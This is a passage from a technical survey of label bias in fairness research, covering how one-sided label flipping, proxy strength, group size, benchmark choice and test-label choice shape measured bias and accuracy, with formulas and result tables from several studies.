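A model can apply a different standard to one group only if its inputs reveal who belongs to that group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) explain this with the law of total probability in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. The probability of a positive label given a person's features is an average of the probabilities for people with those features in each group, and each group's weight is the probability that a person with those features belongs to that group.

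Let w be the probability that someone with certain features belongs to the disadvantaged group, and suppose that both groups have the same true chance p given those features. If only the disadvantaged group's positives are flipped, the observed chance is

(1 − w)p + w(1 − ε+)p = (1 − wε+)p

When the features reveal the group completely, w is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. With ε+ = 0.2, the true chance needed is then 0.625 for the disadvantaged group and 0.5 for everyone else. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) notes that when the features reveal nothing about the group, w is the disadvantaged group's share of the data. Everyone then needs a true chance of about 0.51 if that share is 10%, or about 0.56 if it is 50%.

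Weak proxies for group membership spread the harm from flipped labels across both groups. If the disadvantaged group is small, the harm may be hard to notice. If that group is large, the model can become much worse for everyone while the gap between the groups barely changes.

### The same flips on seven datasets

Ceccon and colleagues tested their one-sided flipping on five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets, changing a share f of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. They repeated each experiment ten times and tested the models on clean labels. They also removed the sensitive attribute from the inputs, so the models could identify the group only through proxies. To measure proxy strength, they trained a separate classifier to predict the group and calculated its AUC, the chance that it correctly ranks a random pair of people from different groups. An AUC of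 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The table shows average results for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images. The positive class is the more desirable outcome, such as a high income, no reoffence, or a diagnosis that leads to treatment. The gap is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The last two columns show the change in each group's true positive rate from no flipping to flipping all the disadvantaged group's positive labels.

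| Dataset (attribute) | Proxy AUC | Gap, f = 0 | Gap, f = 0.2 | Gap, f = 1 | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays (gender) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 46% to 52% | 44% to 3% |
| Adult (marital status) | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 65% to 65% | 29% to 2% |
| Crime (ethnicity) | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 90% to 85% | 57% to 18% |
| Adult (gender) | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 61% to 60% | 53% to 5% |
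| Fitzpatrick17k skin images (skin type) | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 70% to 70% | 61% to 42% |
| German credit (age) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 89% to 79% | 82% to 54% |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 85% to 22% | 68% to 7% |
| Folktables employment data (race) | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 83% to 75% | 79% to 66% |

On Adult, flipping 20% of women's positives lowered their true positive rate from 53% to 40%, while men's stayed at 61%, so the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21. At f = 0.8, the formula predicts that no woman would be accepted if the model recognised sex perfectly, and women's actual true positive rate was 7%. Flipping all of women's positives raised the gap to 0.55. On Folktables, where proxies are much weaker, flipping every positive raised the gap only from 0.05 to 0.09.

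The COMPAS results show how misleading the equal opportunity gap can be. After all the disadvantaged group's positives had been flipped, the gap was slightly smaller than before, although the true positive rate had collapsed in both groups. A different type of model, a support vector classifier, ended up with a true positive rate of zero in both groups and therefore a gap of zero, so anyone who looked only at the gap would conclude that the flips had made the model fair.

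Folktables did not collapse in this way, although its proxies are about as weak. Group size probably explains much of the difference, since Ceccon and colleagues put the disadvantaged group at 11% of Folktables and 40% of COMPAS. If the features carried no information about the group, flipping all of the group's positive labels would raise the true chance needed for a positive prediction to about 0.56 on Folktables and 0.83 on COMPAS.

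The datasets also differ in how predictable their labels are, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of proxies. Ceccon and colleagues therefore varied proxy strength within a dataset by repeatedly removing the feature most correlated with the sensitive attribute and retraining the model. As the proxies weakened, flipping labels widened the gap less, especially on Adult. This is better evidence than the comparison between datasets, although removing a feature can also discard useful information about income.

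Jones and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 11 combinations of medical image dataset and sensitive attribute. They relabelled 25% of one group's positives as negative and trained ten models on the biased labels and ten on the original ones. Where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9, they found no significant loss of accuracy. Above that level, the affected group lost more accuracy the easier it was to recognise. However, all six combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays and all five below it were images of skin or eyes, so the type of image could explain some of the difference.

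They also tested how much group information the trained networks had retained by freezing every layer except the last and retraining that layer to predict the group. In models trained on biased labels, the more group information the images contained, the more the network had retained. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two. This suggests that the flips led the networks to learn group membership because it had become useful for predicting the labels.

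A model can amplify the bias in its training data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) introduced controlled biases into a simple image classification task and found that models amplified them mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class.

### Leaving the disadvantaged group out

Training a model only on the advantaged group excludes the flipped labels. If the features predict the outcome in much the same way for both groups, this model may treat the disadvantaged group better than one trained on that group's corrupted records. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by removing the disadvantaged group from the training data.

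On Adult, leaving out all women raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, the same gap as keeping them and flipping 20% of their positive labels. With 20% of positives flipped, removing the disadvantaged group reduced the average gap in six of the eight comparisons. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that including a group whose labels are biased can be worse for its members than leaving it out.

The evidence for a benefit is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In seven of the eight comparisons, the change was no larger than one standard deviation across runs. The exception was Adult with marital status, where removing unmarried people reduced the gap by 0.13. But removing them also reduced it by 0.07 when no labels were flipped, so the flipped labels account for only part of the improvement. The results show more clearly that adding people with biased labels often brings little benefit.

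### Group size and the choice of cut-off

In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared recognisable and unrecognisable groups within one set of mammograms. The model classified breast tissue as dense or not dense. The recognisable groups were images from three scanner manufacturers, which a classifier could tell apart perfectly. The researchers formed the unrecognisable groups by dividing the images at random into three equal parts, which a classifier could not tell apart. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the less dense of the two "dense" categories as not dense.

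The cut-off for calling an image dense was set so that 10% of the truly non-dense images in a validation set would be false positives. When the validation labels were correct, flipping training labels in a random group had almost no effect on any group's true positive rate. Flipping them in the Fujifilm group, which made up 2.7% of the images, lowered that group's rate from 92% to 75% and left the others almost unchanged. The flipped labels lowered the model's scores for Fujifilm images, but the cut-off was shared by all groups and mostly reflected the much larger Hologic group, so fewer dense Fujifilm images reached it.

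Hologic scanners produced 89% of the images. Flipping labels in that group lowered its true positive rate only from 92% to 90% when the researchers set the cut-off with correct validation labels, but to 52% when the validation labels had the same bias as the training labels. Dense images wrongly labelled as not dense counted as false positives whenever the model classified them correctly, so the researchers needed a much higher cut-off to keep the apparent false positive rate at 10%. The model still separated dense from non-dense tissue well, and most of the harm came from the higher cut-off.

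This comparison avoids the differences between types of image in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. But scanner manufacturers are not social groups, and Stanley and colleagues tested only one flip rate in one direction.

### When the labels are scores

Many institutions score people instead of sorting them into two classes. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, derive a formula for how much bias a model inherits from such scores. They measure a model's bias by taking the same application in a version that presents the applicant as a man and one that presents the applicant as a woman, and comparing the two predicted scores. If the error in the training scores depends only on gender, then

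inherited bias = baseline bias + (average error for men − average error for women) × R

The baseline is the bias of a model trained on the original scores. R measures how much the model's inputs reveal about gender. It is the average difference between the two versions of an application in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. R is close to 1 if changing the presentation makes a woman's application look like a man's, and 0 if the inputs reveal nothing about gender.

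The formula follows from the same averaging over groups. When a model has no direct measure of the error in a score, its best estimate is the average of the two genders' mean errors, weighted by the probability that the applicant belongs to each. Changing the probability of one gender by R changes the estimate by R times the difference between the two means.

Isley and colleagues tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They added b points on average to men's scores and subtracted b from women's, so the average errors differed by 2b. They then trained a model on embeddings of the documents, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The estimated R was 0.91. The baseline was −0.64, a slight bias against men, although its standard error was almost as large. At b = 2.5, the formula therefore gives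 men an advantage of about 3.9 points. In the experiment, the share of women among the top-ranked fifth of applicants fell to almost zero.

A classifier could still predict gender from the embeddings after names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender were removed, though its AUC fell from 99.6% to 81%. Replacing the embeddings with 396 measures chosen with admissions staff, such as grades and work experience, lowered the AUC to 62%, and the model inherited almost no bias.

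This protection works only if the error is tied to gender itself. In another test, Isley and colleagues rewarded applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The model based on the 396 measures still showed no bias when the gender presentation changed, but the quality of the admitted class declined because those measures included the applicant's subject. A model can therefore learn label bias through a relevant qualification even if it cannot recognise the group.

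The baseline term also complicates the usual explanation of Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Isley and colleagues argue that a model can do this even when its labels are correct. If its inputs omit something that is relevant to the job and correlated with gender, the model can use gender as a proxy for the missing information.

Adding errors to scores and flipping classes also distribute the harm differently. Isley and colleagues lower all women's scores by the same amount on average. Flipping positives lowers the observed chance of a positive label by ε₊p, so the people most likely to be positive lose the most.

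### When more information makes predictions worse

An extra feature should not make the best possible prediction worse if the labels are correct and there is enough data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that it can when the labels are biased, because a feature may be weakly related to the true outcome but strongly related to the errors in the labels. In the admissions experiment, models that used the embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than the model that used only the 396 measures, but the model with only the 396 measures predicted the original scores most accurately.

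However, revealing the group does not always lead a model to reproduce the original bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses data from police searches, where the outcome is known only for people who were searched. If officers search African Americans on weaker grounds, those searches find contraband less often, and a model trained on the results may rate African Americans as less likely to be carrying it. This reversal, which comes from selection bias rather than label bias, can occur even if the model does not use race directly but can infer it from other features. Such proxies let a model learn a difference between groups, but which group the difference favours depends on how the data arose.

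### Uniform noise as a comparison

If equal flipping leaves a cut-off of 0.5 in place, applying it to both groups should lower accuracy in practice without creating a new gap in the model's decisions. Vargas and Delgadillo (2026) partly tested this in *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*. They flipped up to 40% of the class labels, the sensitive attribute or both in four datasets, at random and regardless of group. They trained three types of classifier and repeated each experiment ten times.

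Label noise reduced accuracy on three of the datasets, but the pattern on COMPAS was less consistent. The fairness gap, which is the average of the absolute gaps in true positive and false positive rates, mostly stayed the same or fell. Adding noise to both the labels and the attribute had much the same effect as adding it to the labels alone. Noise in the attribute alone barely affected accuracy and slightly reduced the fairness gap on most datasets.

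Vargas and Delgadillo warn that the measure may indicate fairness where there is none. Their design makes this more likely, because they added the noise before splitting the data into training and test sets. As a result, both the test labels and the group memberships used to calculate the gaps contained errors.

Suppose that half of each group is truly positive and that a classifier has true positive rates of 80% and 60% but a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. The gaps in true and false positive rates average 10 points. Flipping 40% of the test labels changes the measured true positive rates to 56% and 44% and the measured false positive rates to 44% and 36%. The average gap is still 10 points, but the measured gap in true positive rates falls from 20 points to 12 even though the classifier has not changed.

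## Choosing the dataset, the sensitive attribute and the positive class

An experimenter can inject group-dependent noise into any dataset that has a binary label and a feature that splits the records into two groups. Some researchers use fairness benchmarks, which are datasets about people that include a real sensitive attribute and a socially important outcome. Others treat one feature of a general machine learning dataset as sensitive. The benchmarks are more realistic, but there are good reasons to doubt their labels. General datasets are plentiful, but the choice of groups and the direction of the bias are arbitrary.

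### The fairness benchmarks

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) surveyed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021. Adult appeared in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35, while more than 100 other datasets appeared only once. Studies that inject label noise often use the same three datasets. Wang and colleagues used Adult and COMPAS, Ceccon and colleagues used all three, and *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) flipped labels by sex in Adult and by age in German Credit.

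Adult comes from a US Census Bureau survey of March 1994. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt it from the original records, which include exact incomes, and found that its $50,000 threshold is unusually high. The median income was $26,000, and the threshold was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A classifier that predicted an income below the threshold for every woman would therefore be right about 89% of the time, and logistic regression reached only 92.7%.

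Ding and colleagues then varied the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000. This substantially changed the fairness gaps and the effectiveness of three methods for removing them. Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. The threshold also determines how many labels a given flip rate changes. Flipping 20% of women's positive labels in Adult makes about 2% of all women's labels wrong. If a lower threshold made 40% of women's labels positive, the same flip rate would make 8% of their labels wrong.

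Some of Adult's labels are probably wrong already, since people tend to under-report their income in household surveys. A more basic problem is that the label records a fact about a person, not someone's judgement of them. If employers underpaid women in 1994, that is historical bias in Baumann and colleagues' sense, not an error in the label. Flipping women's labels simulates recording well-paid women as badly paid, which has no obvious counterpart in real discrimination.

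COMPAS concerns a real decision, but its labels are less trustworthy. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the data for its 2016 investigation of the COMPAS risk assessment tool. The label records whether police arrested a defendant for a new offence within two years, so it has all the problems of using arrests to measure crime. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a processing error. ProPublica required at least two years of follow-up for people without a new offence but not for reoffenders, which raised the recorded two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

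If the correction removes only reoffenders, these rates imply that nearly a third of the reoffenders in the file should not be there. This error is selection bias rather than label bias. Barenstein found that it had little effect on false positive and false negative rates, so it should distort equalized odds less than any measure that depends directly on the base rate.

In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object to experiments that treat such data as correct and then corrupt them further. They point out that the features contain errors too, because they include past arrests, which reflect the same policing as the rearrest label. The hidden errors are therefore likely to depend on a person's features, whereas noise is usually injected at random within a group and class. Bao and colleagues add that realistic noise rates are hard to set for criminal justice data because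 there is no true record of offending to compare with.

German Credit contains 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. The label shows whether they repaid as agreed. Applicants whom the bank refused are missing, and the curators deliberately oversampled bad loans, which make up 300 of the 1,000. The dataset combines sex and marital status in one feature, and its original documentation described the codes wrongly. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version, explains that single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from this feature. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* found that researchers still used sex as the sensitive attribute for years. An experimenter who used the feature to flip women's labels would miss some women or flip some men's labels.

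Age is a safer choice. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* splits borrowers at age 30, and Ceccon and colleagues split them at 25. The cutoff of 25 leaves a very small disadvantaged group. Only 19% of borrowers are 25 or under, and 58% of those are good risks. With 80% of the data used for training, flipping a fifth of the group's positive labels changes only about 18 labels. The test set is a tenth of the data, so it contains about 11 young borrowers with good credit, and each of them moves the group's true positive rate by 9 percentage points. Before any flipping, Ceccon and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across runs. Sampling error in a test set of this size would produce almost that much variation.

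### Adding known errors to unknown ones

Hidden label errors in a benchmark can change the apparent effect of the injected ones. Suppose a random fifth of the disadvantaged group's true positives are already labeled negative, and the experimenter flips a fifth of the remaining positives. Then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the true positives keep a positive label, so the real flip rate ε+ is 0.36, although the experimenter set it to 0.2.

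In the invented group used earlier, flipping a fifth of the positives lowers the true positive rate from 75% to 61%, a loss of 14 points. With the hidden errors, the model trained on the supposedly clean labels already has a rate of 61%, and the injected flips lower it to 39%. The experimenter would see a loss of 22 points and attribute all of it to a flip rate of 0.2. They would not detect the mistake using test labels with the same hidden errors, because the recorded positives would still be a random sample of the true ones.

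Injected label noise can offset hidden errors in the other direction. If the records list a fifth of the group's true negatives as positive, the baseline model accepts people whose true chance of being positive is above 0.375. After the experimenter flips a fifth of the recorded positives to negative, the model accepts those above 0.53, which is close to the correct cut-off of 0.5. It then makes better decisions than the baseline, although the experimenter regards it as damaged.

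Researchers know that their starting labels may be wrong. Ceccon and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "unbiased" test data they mean only random samples of the original dataset with no bias added. Their experiments can show how a model responds to additional errors, but to attribute the observed damage to a certain total amount of discrimination, they would need evidence about the errors already present.

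### General datasets with an invented sensitive attribute

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used nine datasets from OpenML, a public repository for machine learning. They keep the usual sensitive attribute and positive class for fairness benchmarks, and choose both arbitrarily for any other dataset. They see the larger supply of data as an important advantage of this approach.

Their paper gives the size and base rate of each group, but it does not name the features they treated as sensitive or the classes they called positive. The PyPI page for their software, *fair_lnc_evaluation*, does not name them either and refers users to a folder of examples. Some of the datasets describe advertisements, chemicals or websites rather than people, so no real group could suffer from the simulated bias. The dataset called "credit" has 653 records and is not German Credit.

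The table shows how the injected bias changes the labels, calculated from their figures. "Protected" again means the group that receives positive labels, and the gap is that group's base rate minus the other group's, in percentage points. The last two columns show the noise rate τ at which the two groups' recorded base rates become equal.

| Dataset | Base rate, protected | Base rate, others | Original gap | Gap after positive bias, τ = 0.2 | τ that closes the gap, positive bias | τ that closes the gap, balanced bias |
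|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ads | 34% | 33% | +1 | +14 | none | none |
| bank | 24% | 43% | −19 | −4 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| biodeg | 5% | 39% | −34 | −15 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| churn | 21% | 37% | −16 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| credit | 47% | 45% | +2 | +13 | none | none |
| monks1 | 49% | 51% | −2 | +8 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| phishing | 59% | 49% | +10 | +18 | none | none |
| sick | 12% | 47% | −35 | −17 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
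| vote | 54% | 63% | −9 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The closing rates come from setting the earlier gap formulas to zero. For positive bias, this gives

τ = (πO − πP) / (1 − πP)

and for balanced bias

τ = (πO − πP) / (1 + πO − πP)

In "bank", the protected group's base rate starts 19 points below the other group's. Positive bias closes this gap at τ = 0.25 and puts the protected group ahead only at higher rates. Balanced bias also lowers the other group's base rate, so it closes the gap at a τ of about 0.16. In "biodeg", where only 5% of the protected group is positive, positive bias closes the gap at a τ of about 0.36.

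The same noise rate therefore has opposite effects on different datasets. Positive bias at τ = 0.2 gives the protected group an 18-point lead in "phishing" but leaves it 17 points behind in "sick". Across all nine datasets, the average absolute gap between groups falls from about 14 points to 10, whereas balanced bias at the same rate leaves it at about 14. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measure fairness by the absolute difference between groups, so a model that follows the labels in "bank" could appear to become fairer as they add discrimination.

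The labels still contain errors when the gap in base rates closes. At τ = 0.25 in "bank", 19% of the protected group's labels are wrong, and every error gives a positive label to someone whose original label was negative. If the original labels are correct, the procedure favours the protected group from the first change. If discrimination caused the original gap, some of the changes may correct it. Massaging, a repair method that Legast and colleagues test, also turns negative labels positive in the group with the lower base rate, but it selects cases near the decision boundary and changes labels in the other group too. An analyst who doesn't know why the base rates differ cannot tell whether the altered labels contain more or less discrimination than the originals.

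Swapping the protected and unprotected values of a feature can matter more than the noise rate. If the group with the 43% base rate in "bank" received the positive labels, τ = 0.2 would raise its base rate to about 54% and widen its lead over the other group from 19 points to 30.

The base rates may also partly reflect how the researchers prepared the data. Four of the nine datasets have 33% positives overall, which suggests that the researchers discarded part of the larger class, though the paper does not mention this. Discarding negatives raises both groups' base rates and so changes the τ at which the gap closes.

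Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets may not resemble real cases of discrimination, because they chose the attributes and classes arbitrarily. They recommend repeating the experiments on fairness benchmarks. In their follow-up, *Fair-OBNC*, they switched to a fraud-detection dataset.

### A larger supply of real attributes

Researchers can now go beyond three benchmarks without inventing sensitive attributes. Ding and colleagues created five prediction tasks, including income, employment and public health insurance, from a newer and much larger US census survey. Each task comes in 255 versions, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each of five years, and every version records age, race and sex. Experimenters can also set their own threshold for the income task. Most of these labels are facts about people's lives, so they have the same problem as Adult's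 when used as stand-ins for biased judgements.

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 tabular datasets with real sensitive attributes. Combining each dataset with its available attributes gave 136 test cases, far more than the nine in the OpenML experiment. The researchers compared seven methods for making models fairer on five random splits of the data in each case, without injecting noise. The ranking of the methods varied considerably and none was consistently best, so someone who compares methods on only a few convenient datasets could easily choose the wrong one.

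They then trained models to predict from a dataset's properties how well each method would work. How easily the other features reveal the sensitive attribute was influential for all seven methods. The difference in base rates was critical for some methods and negligible for others. Both properties also affect what injected label noise does, and choosing a dataset arbitrarily leaves them to chance, so an experimenter who declares a feature sensitive should report them.

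The collection is broad, but nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States. Sizes across the collection range from 118 records to more than 3.2 million. Having more datasets to choose from also does not show that their labels are correct.

### Which class counts as positive

The choice of positive class determines whether an injection procedure simulates a favour or a harm. In Ceccon and colleagues' COMPAS data, for example, about 52% of African-American defendants and 39% of white defendants have a recorded reoffence, a gap of 13 points. Suppose an experimenter applies positive bias to African-American defendants with τ = 0.2.

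With the same data, group and noise rate, the result depends on which class the program codes as 1. If the positive class is "reoffended", the procedure relabels some of the group's non-reoffenders as reoffenders, which raises the group's recorded reoffending rate to 62% and widens the gap to 23 points. If the positive class is "did not reoffend", the procedure relabels some reoffenders as non-reoffenders, so the rate falls to 42% and the gap shrinks to 3 points.

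The number of errors changes too, because setting labels to positive changes only those that were negative. In "bank", positive bias at τ = 0.2 makes 15% of the protected group's labels wrong and shrinks the gap from 19 points to 4. If the experimenter swapped the classes, only 5% would be wrong, but the gap would grow to 24 points.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge that a positive label is not always good, but do not expect this to affect their conclusions. This is reasonable for demographic parity and equalized odds, because their gaps stay the same size if the two classes swap names and nothing else changes. Equal opportunity and predictive equality swap, however, because the true positive rate with one class as positive is 1 minus the false positive rate with the other as positive. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues present their fairness results in terms of predictive equality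 and report that the other measures led to the same conclusions. If the classes were renamed, the same figures would describe equal opportunity.

Swapping the positive and negative classes before injecting the noise changes which labels become wrong, as it does in "bank" and COMPAS, whereas renaming them afterwards changes only how the results are described. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which class is coded as positive, and results pooled from several datasets can mix cases where the noise simulates favouring a group with cases where it simulates harming one.

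Ceccon and colleagues always code the more desirable outcome as positive, so that removing a group's positive labels harms it. For medical images, they assume that a diagnosis is the desirable outcome, but this depends on how the diagnosis is used. A missed diagnosis harms a patient who needs care, but a positive label could be a disadvantage if an insurer used it to set prices.

Simson and colleagues' software codes the preferable outcome as positive by default if the dataset's annotations identify one. Otherwise, it can divide the classes into majority and minority. This rule works for training a classifier, but the majority class could be a benefit in one dataset and a harm in another. Anyone adding one-sided noise to a large collection of datasets would have to check each dataset's coding first.

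### Real data with almost no initial gap

Legast and colleagues largely avoid the problem of initial gaps by starting with real data in which the groups' base rates are almost equal. They treat these data as the "fair world" and then lower the scores of boys or men. The positive class is passing a course, which is clearly a benefit. Their four datasets come from the Portuguese school records and the Open University records (OULAD) described earlier.

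| Dataset | Students | Boys or men | Pass rate | Gap (boys or men minus girls or women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 649 | 40.9% | 84.6% | −5.7 points |
| StudentBalanced | 532 | 50% | 81.2% | 0 |
| OULAD, science and technology course | 7,040 | 81.7% | 48.2% | −2.5 points |
| OULAD, social science course | 7,632 | 11.6% | 48.7% | −2.6 points |

Lowering boys' or men's scores widens these small gaps, or creates one in StudentBalanced, so it is clear whom the bias harms. The two OULAD courses are similar in size, pass rate and initial gap, but men are a large majority on one and a small minority on the other. An experimenter can therefore use them to compare the effect of the same bias on a large group and a small one, although the courses differ in other ways too.

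Even when the gap is small, some injection procedures can have unpredictable effects. In Student, τ would have to be about 0.3 for positive bias in favour of boys to close a gap of less than 6 points, because about 81% of boys already pass and the procedure can change only the labels of those who fail. On the OULAD science course, where about half the men pass, the same procedure would close the gap at a τ of about 0.05.

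Legast and colleagues made StudentBalanced by randomly removing girls who had passed until the groups were equal in size and in number of passes. The totals imply that 333 of the 383 girls and 216 of the 266 boys originally passed, so the researchers removed 117 girls, more than a third of those who had passed. Removing only girls who passed is itself a form of selection bias. If girls did do better on the course, the balanced version represents them less accurately than the original.

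Equal base rates are weak evidence that labels are correct. Legast and colleagues justify their choice by assuming that all groups are similar in the fair world, an assumption researchers call "We are All Equal". They also assume that every student received the label they deserved, but neither assumption follows from the data.

Suppose 60% of girls and 50% of boys deserve to pass, but teachers wrongly fail one in six of the deserving girls. The recorded pass rate is then 50% for both groups, but only because of discrimination. Errors can also cancel out. If half of each group deserves to pass, and teachers misjudge a fifth of the deserving girls and a fifth of the undeserving girls, the pass rates stay equal.

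If the true base rates are equal, equal recorded rates rule out some kinds of bias, such as one-sided flipping, which would have produced a gap. In general, equal recorded rates then show only that label errors shift both groups' base rates by the same net amount. They do not show how many errors there are or whether the errors affect the same kinds of people in each group. Unequal recorded rates do not show that labels are wrong, since Adult's income gap could appear in accurate records.

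For OULAD, Legast and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that accounted for relationships among the features and found that gender had very little effect on the final result. This makes it less likely that the university graded men and women very differently, but the analysis used the same recorded results and could not check whether each student deserved to pass. It also covered only gender, and the labels could be biased with respect to disability, age or region, which are also in the records.

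Legast and colleagues accept that their real data may contain bias, but argue that they can still measure the difference between a given starting point and a distorted version of it. This is a sound defence of the comparison, which is easier to interpret when the initial gap between groups is small. However, starting with a small gap limits the data to settings where the groups' recorded outcomes are already similar. Both of their sources are about education, whereas much of the concern about biased labels comes from policing, lending and hiring, where recorded outcomes often differ widely between groups and the reasons are disputed.

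## Which labels to test the model against

After an experimenter flips labels, every person has two labels, the original and the observed one. The experimenter can test models against either, and the choice can reverse their ranking. A model that has undone the injected discrimination may look both inaccurate and unfair when tested against the observed labels.

### Three sets of test labels

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues test their models on three versions of the test data, each of which stands for a different situation.

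| Test labels | Situation | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, with the injected errors | The discrimination that affected the training data continues | Trained on observed or corrected labels |
| Original | The discrimination has ended since the training data were collected | Trained on original, observed or corrected labels |
| Corrected | The discrimination has ended, but nobody has the true labels, so the analyst must estimate them | Trained on corrected labels |

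Suppose a company trains a hiring model on its recruiters' past decisions and tests it on decisions that the same recruiters made last month. Those decisions are observed labels, so a high score means that the model predicts the recruiters' choices well, including the unfair ones. If the company has since adopted a fair procedure, it can test the model on the results of that procedure, which correspond to original labels. A company that trusts none of its records has to rely on corrected labels.

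Oliveira e Silva and colleagues imitated a company without trustworthy records by applying the same correction method to the training labels and the observed test labels. They then checked the results against the original labels, which such a company would not have. Three of the six correction methods tended to overstate the models' AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Another slightly understated it. All six gave gaps in false positive rates close to those on the original labels, although the three that overstated AUC also slightly understated discrimination at high noise rates.

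These methods probably inflate the scores because they change labels that disagree with a classifier's predictions, which leaves fewer hard cases in the test set. In the extreme case, an analyst who replaced every test label with the model's own prediction would measure 100% accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues advise interpreting such results cautiously, and suggest that a larger study could correct the test data with a different method or a combination of methods.

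### How a fairer model can look less accurate

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of each are qualified. The recruiters accept all 40 qualified men but require higher test scores from women, so they reject the 10 qualified women with the lowest scores. One model learns this double standard exactly, while another applies the men's standard to everyone.

| | Double standard | Same standard for all |
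|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 40 | 40 |
| Women accepted | 30 | 40 |
| Accuracy on the recruiters' labels | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the original labels | 95% | 100% |
| Equalized odds gap on the recruiters' labels | 0 points | 14 points |
| Equalized odds gap on the original labels | 25 points | 0 points |
| Demographic parity gap on either set of labels | 10 points | 0 points |

Under the recruiters' labels, the second model's 10 additional correct decisions count as mistakes. An analyst who has only those labels would conclude that closing the 10-point gap in acceptance rates lowers accuracy by 5 points, although it raises accuracy by 5 points on the original labels.

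The same reversal can occur when the errors are random and no model can learn which labels are wrong. In the invented group used earlier, people's true chances of being positive are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a random fifth of the group's positives are relabelled as negative, a model that learns the observed labels accepts people with a true chance above 0.625 instead of 0.5. Moving the cut-off back to 0.5 raises the model's accuracy on the original labels from 73.4% to 75%, but lowers its accuracy on the observed labels from 71.3% to 70%.

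The people affected by the move have true chances between 0.5 and 0.625, so most of them are truly positive. Their observed chances are between 0.4 and 0.5, so most of them are recorded as negative. The cut-off of 0.625 maximises accuracy on the observed labels, so any change to it must look like a loss on those labels. The differences in accuracy are less than 2 points in each direction, which an experimenter could easily miss in a small test set.

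### Which measures the test labels distort

Of the fairness measures introduced earlier, only demographic parity does not depend on the test labels. Favier and colleagues state formally that label bias leaves the features and the groups unchanged, so with enough data a model's demographic parity gap is the same on biased and unbiased data.

Legast and colleagues confirmed this by calculating five measures for each of their models on both fair and biased test labels. The choice of labels did not affect demographic parity or a measure of whether similar people receive the same prediction. It changed accuracy, equalized odds and the generalized entropy index, which measures how unevenly a model's mistakes benefit different people. The index always indicated less unfairness on the biased labels than on the fair ones.

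Some label-based measures can stay accurate despite particular kinds of label error. Suppose a group contains 200 true positives and 300 true negatives, and a model has a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%. If the test data list a random 40 of the positives as negative, the measured true positive rate should stay at about 75%, because the other 160 are a random sample of the true positives. But the model accepts about 30 of the 40 mislabelled people, who now count as false positives, so the measured false positive rate rises to about 31%.

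A model with the same true error rates in both groups would then seem to violate predictive equality and equalized odds by 6 points, but would still satisfy equal opportunity. Equal opportunity can be mismeasured too when the label errors depend on people's features. In the hiring example, the recruiters misjudged only the lowest-scoring qualified women, so the model with the double standard has a true positive rate for women of 100% on the recruiters' labels but 75% on the original labels.

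Selection bias can distort demographic parity too, because it changes who is in the test set. In the earlier fraud example, a perfect model would flag 10% of all non-Dutch parents but 20% of those in the file with selection bias. Legast and colleagues found that selection bias distorted all five measures, although the largest discrepancies were smaller than those from label bias.

### The fairness-accuracy trade-off

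Many studies have found that making a model fairer reduces its accuracy. This is to be expected, because a fairness constraint rules out some of the possible models, and the best remaining model cannot fit the data better than the best model overall.

Wick, Panda and Tristan argue in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) that this trade-off can be an artefact of the test labels. They object that researchers cite label bias as a reason to make models fairer, but measure accuracy against labels with the same bias. Some of a fair model's corrections then count as errors, as in the hiring example.

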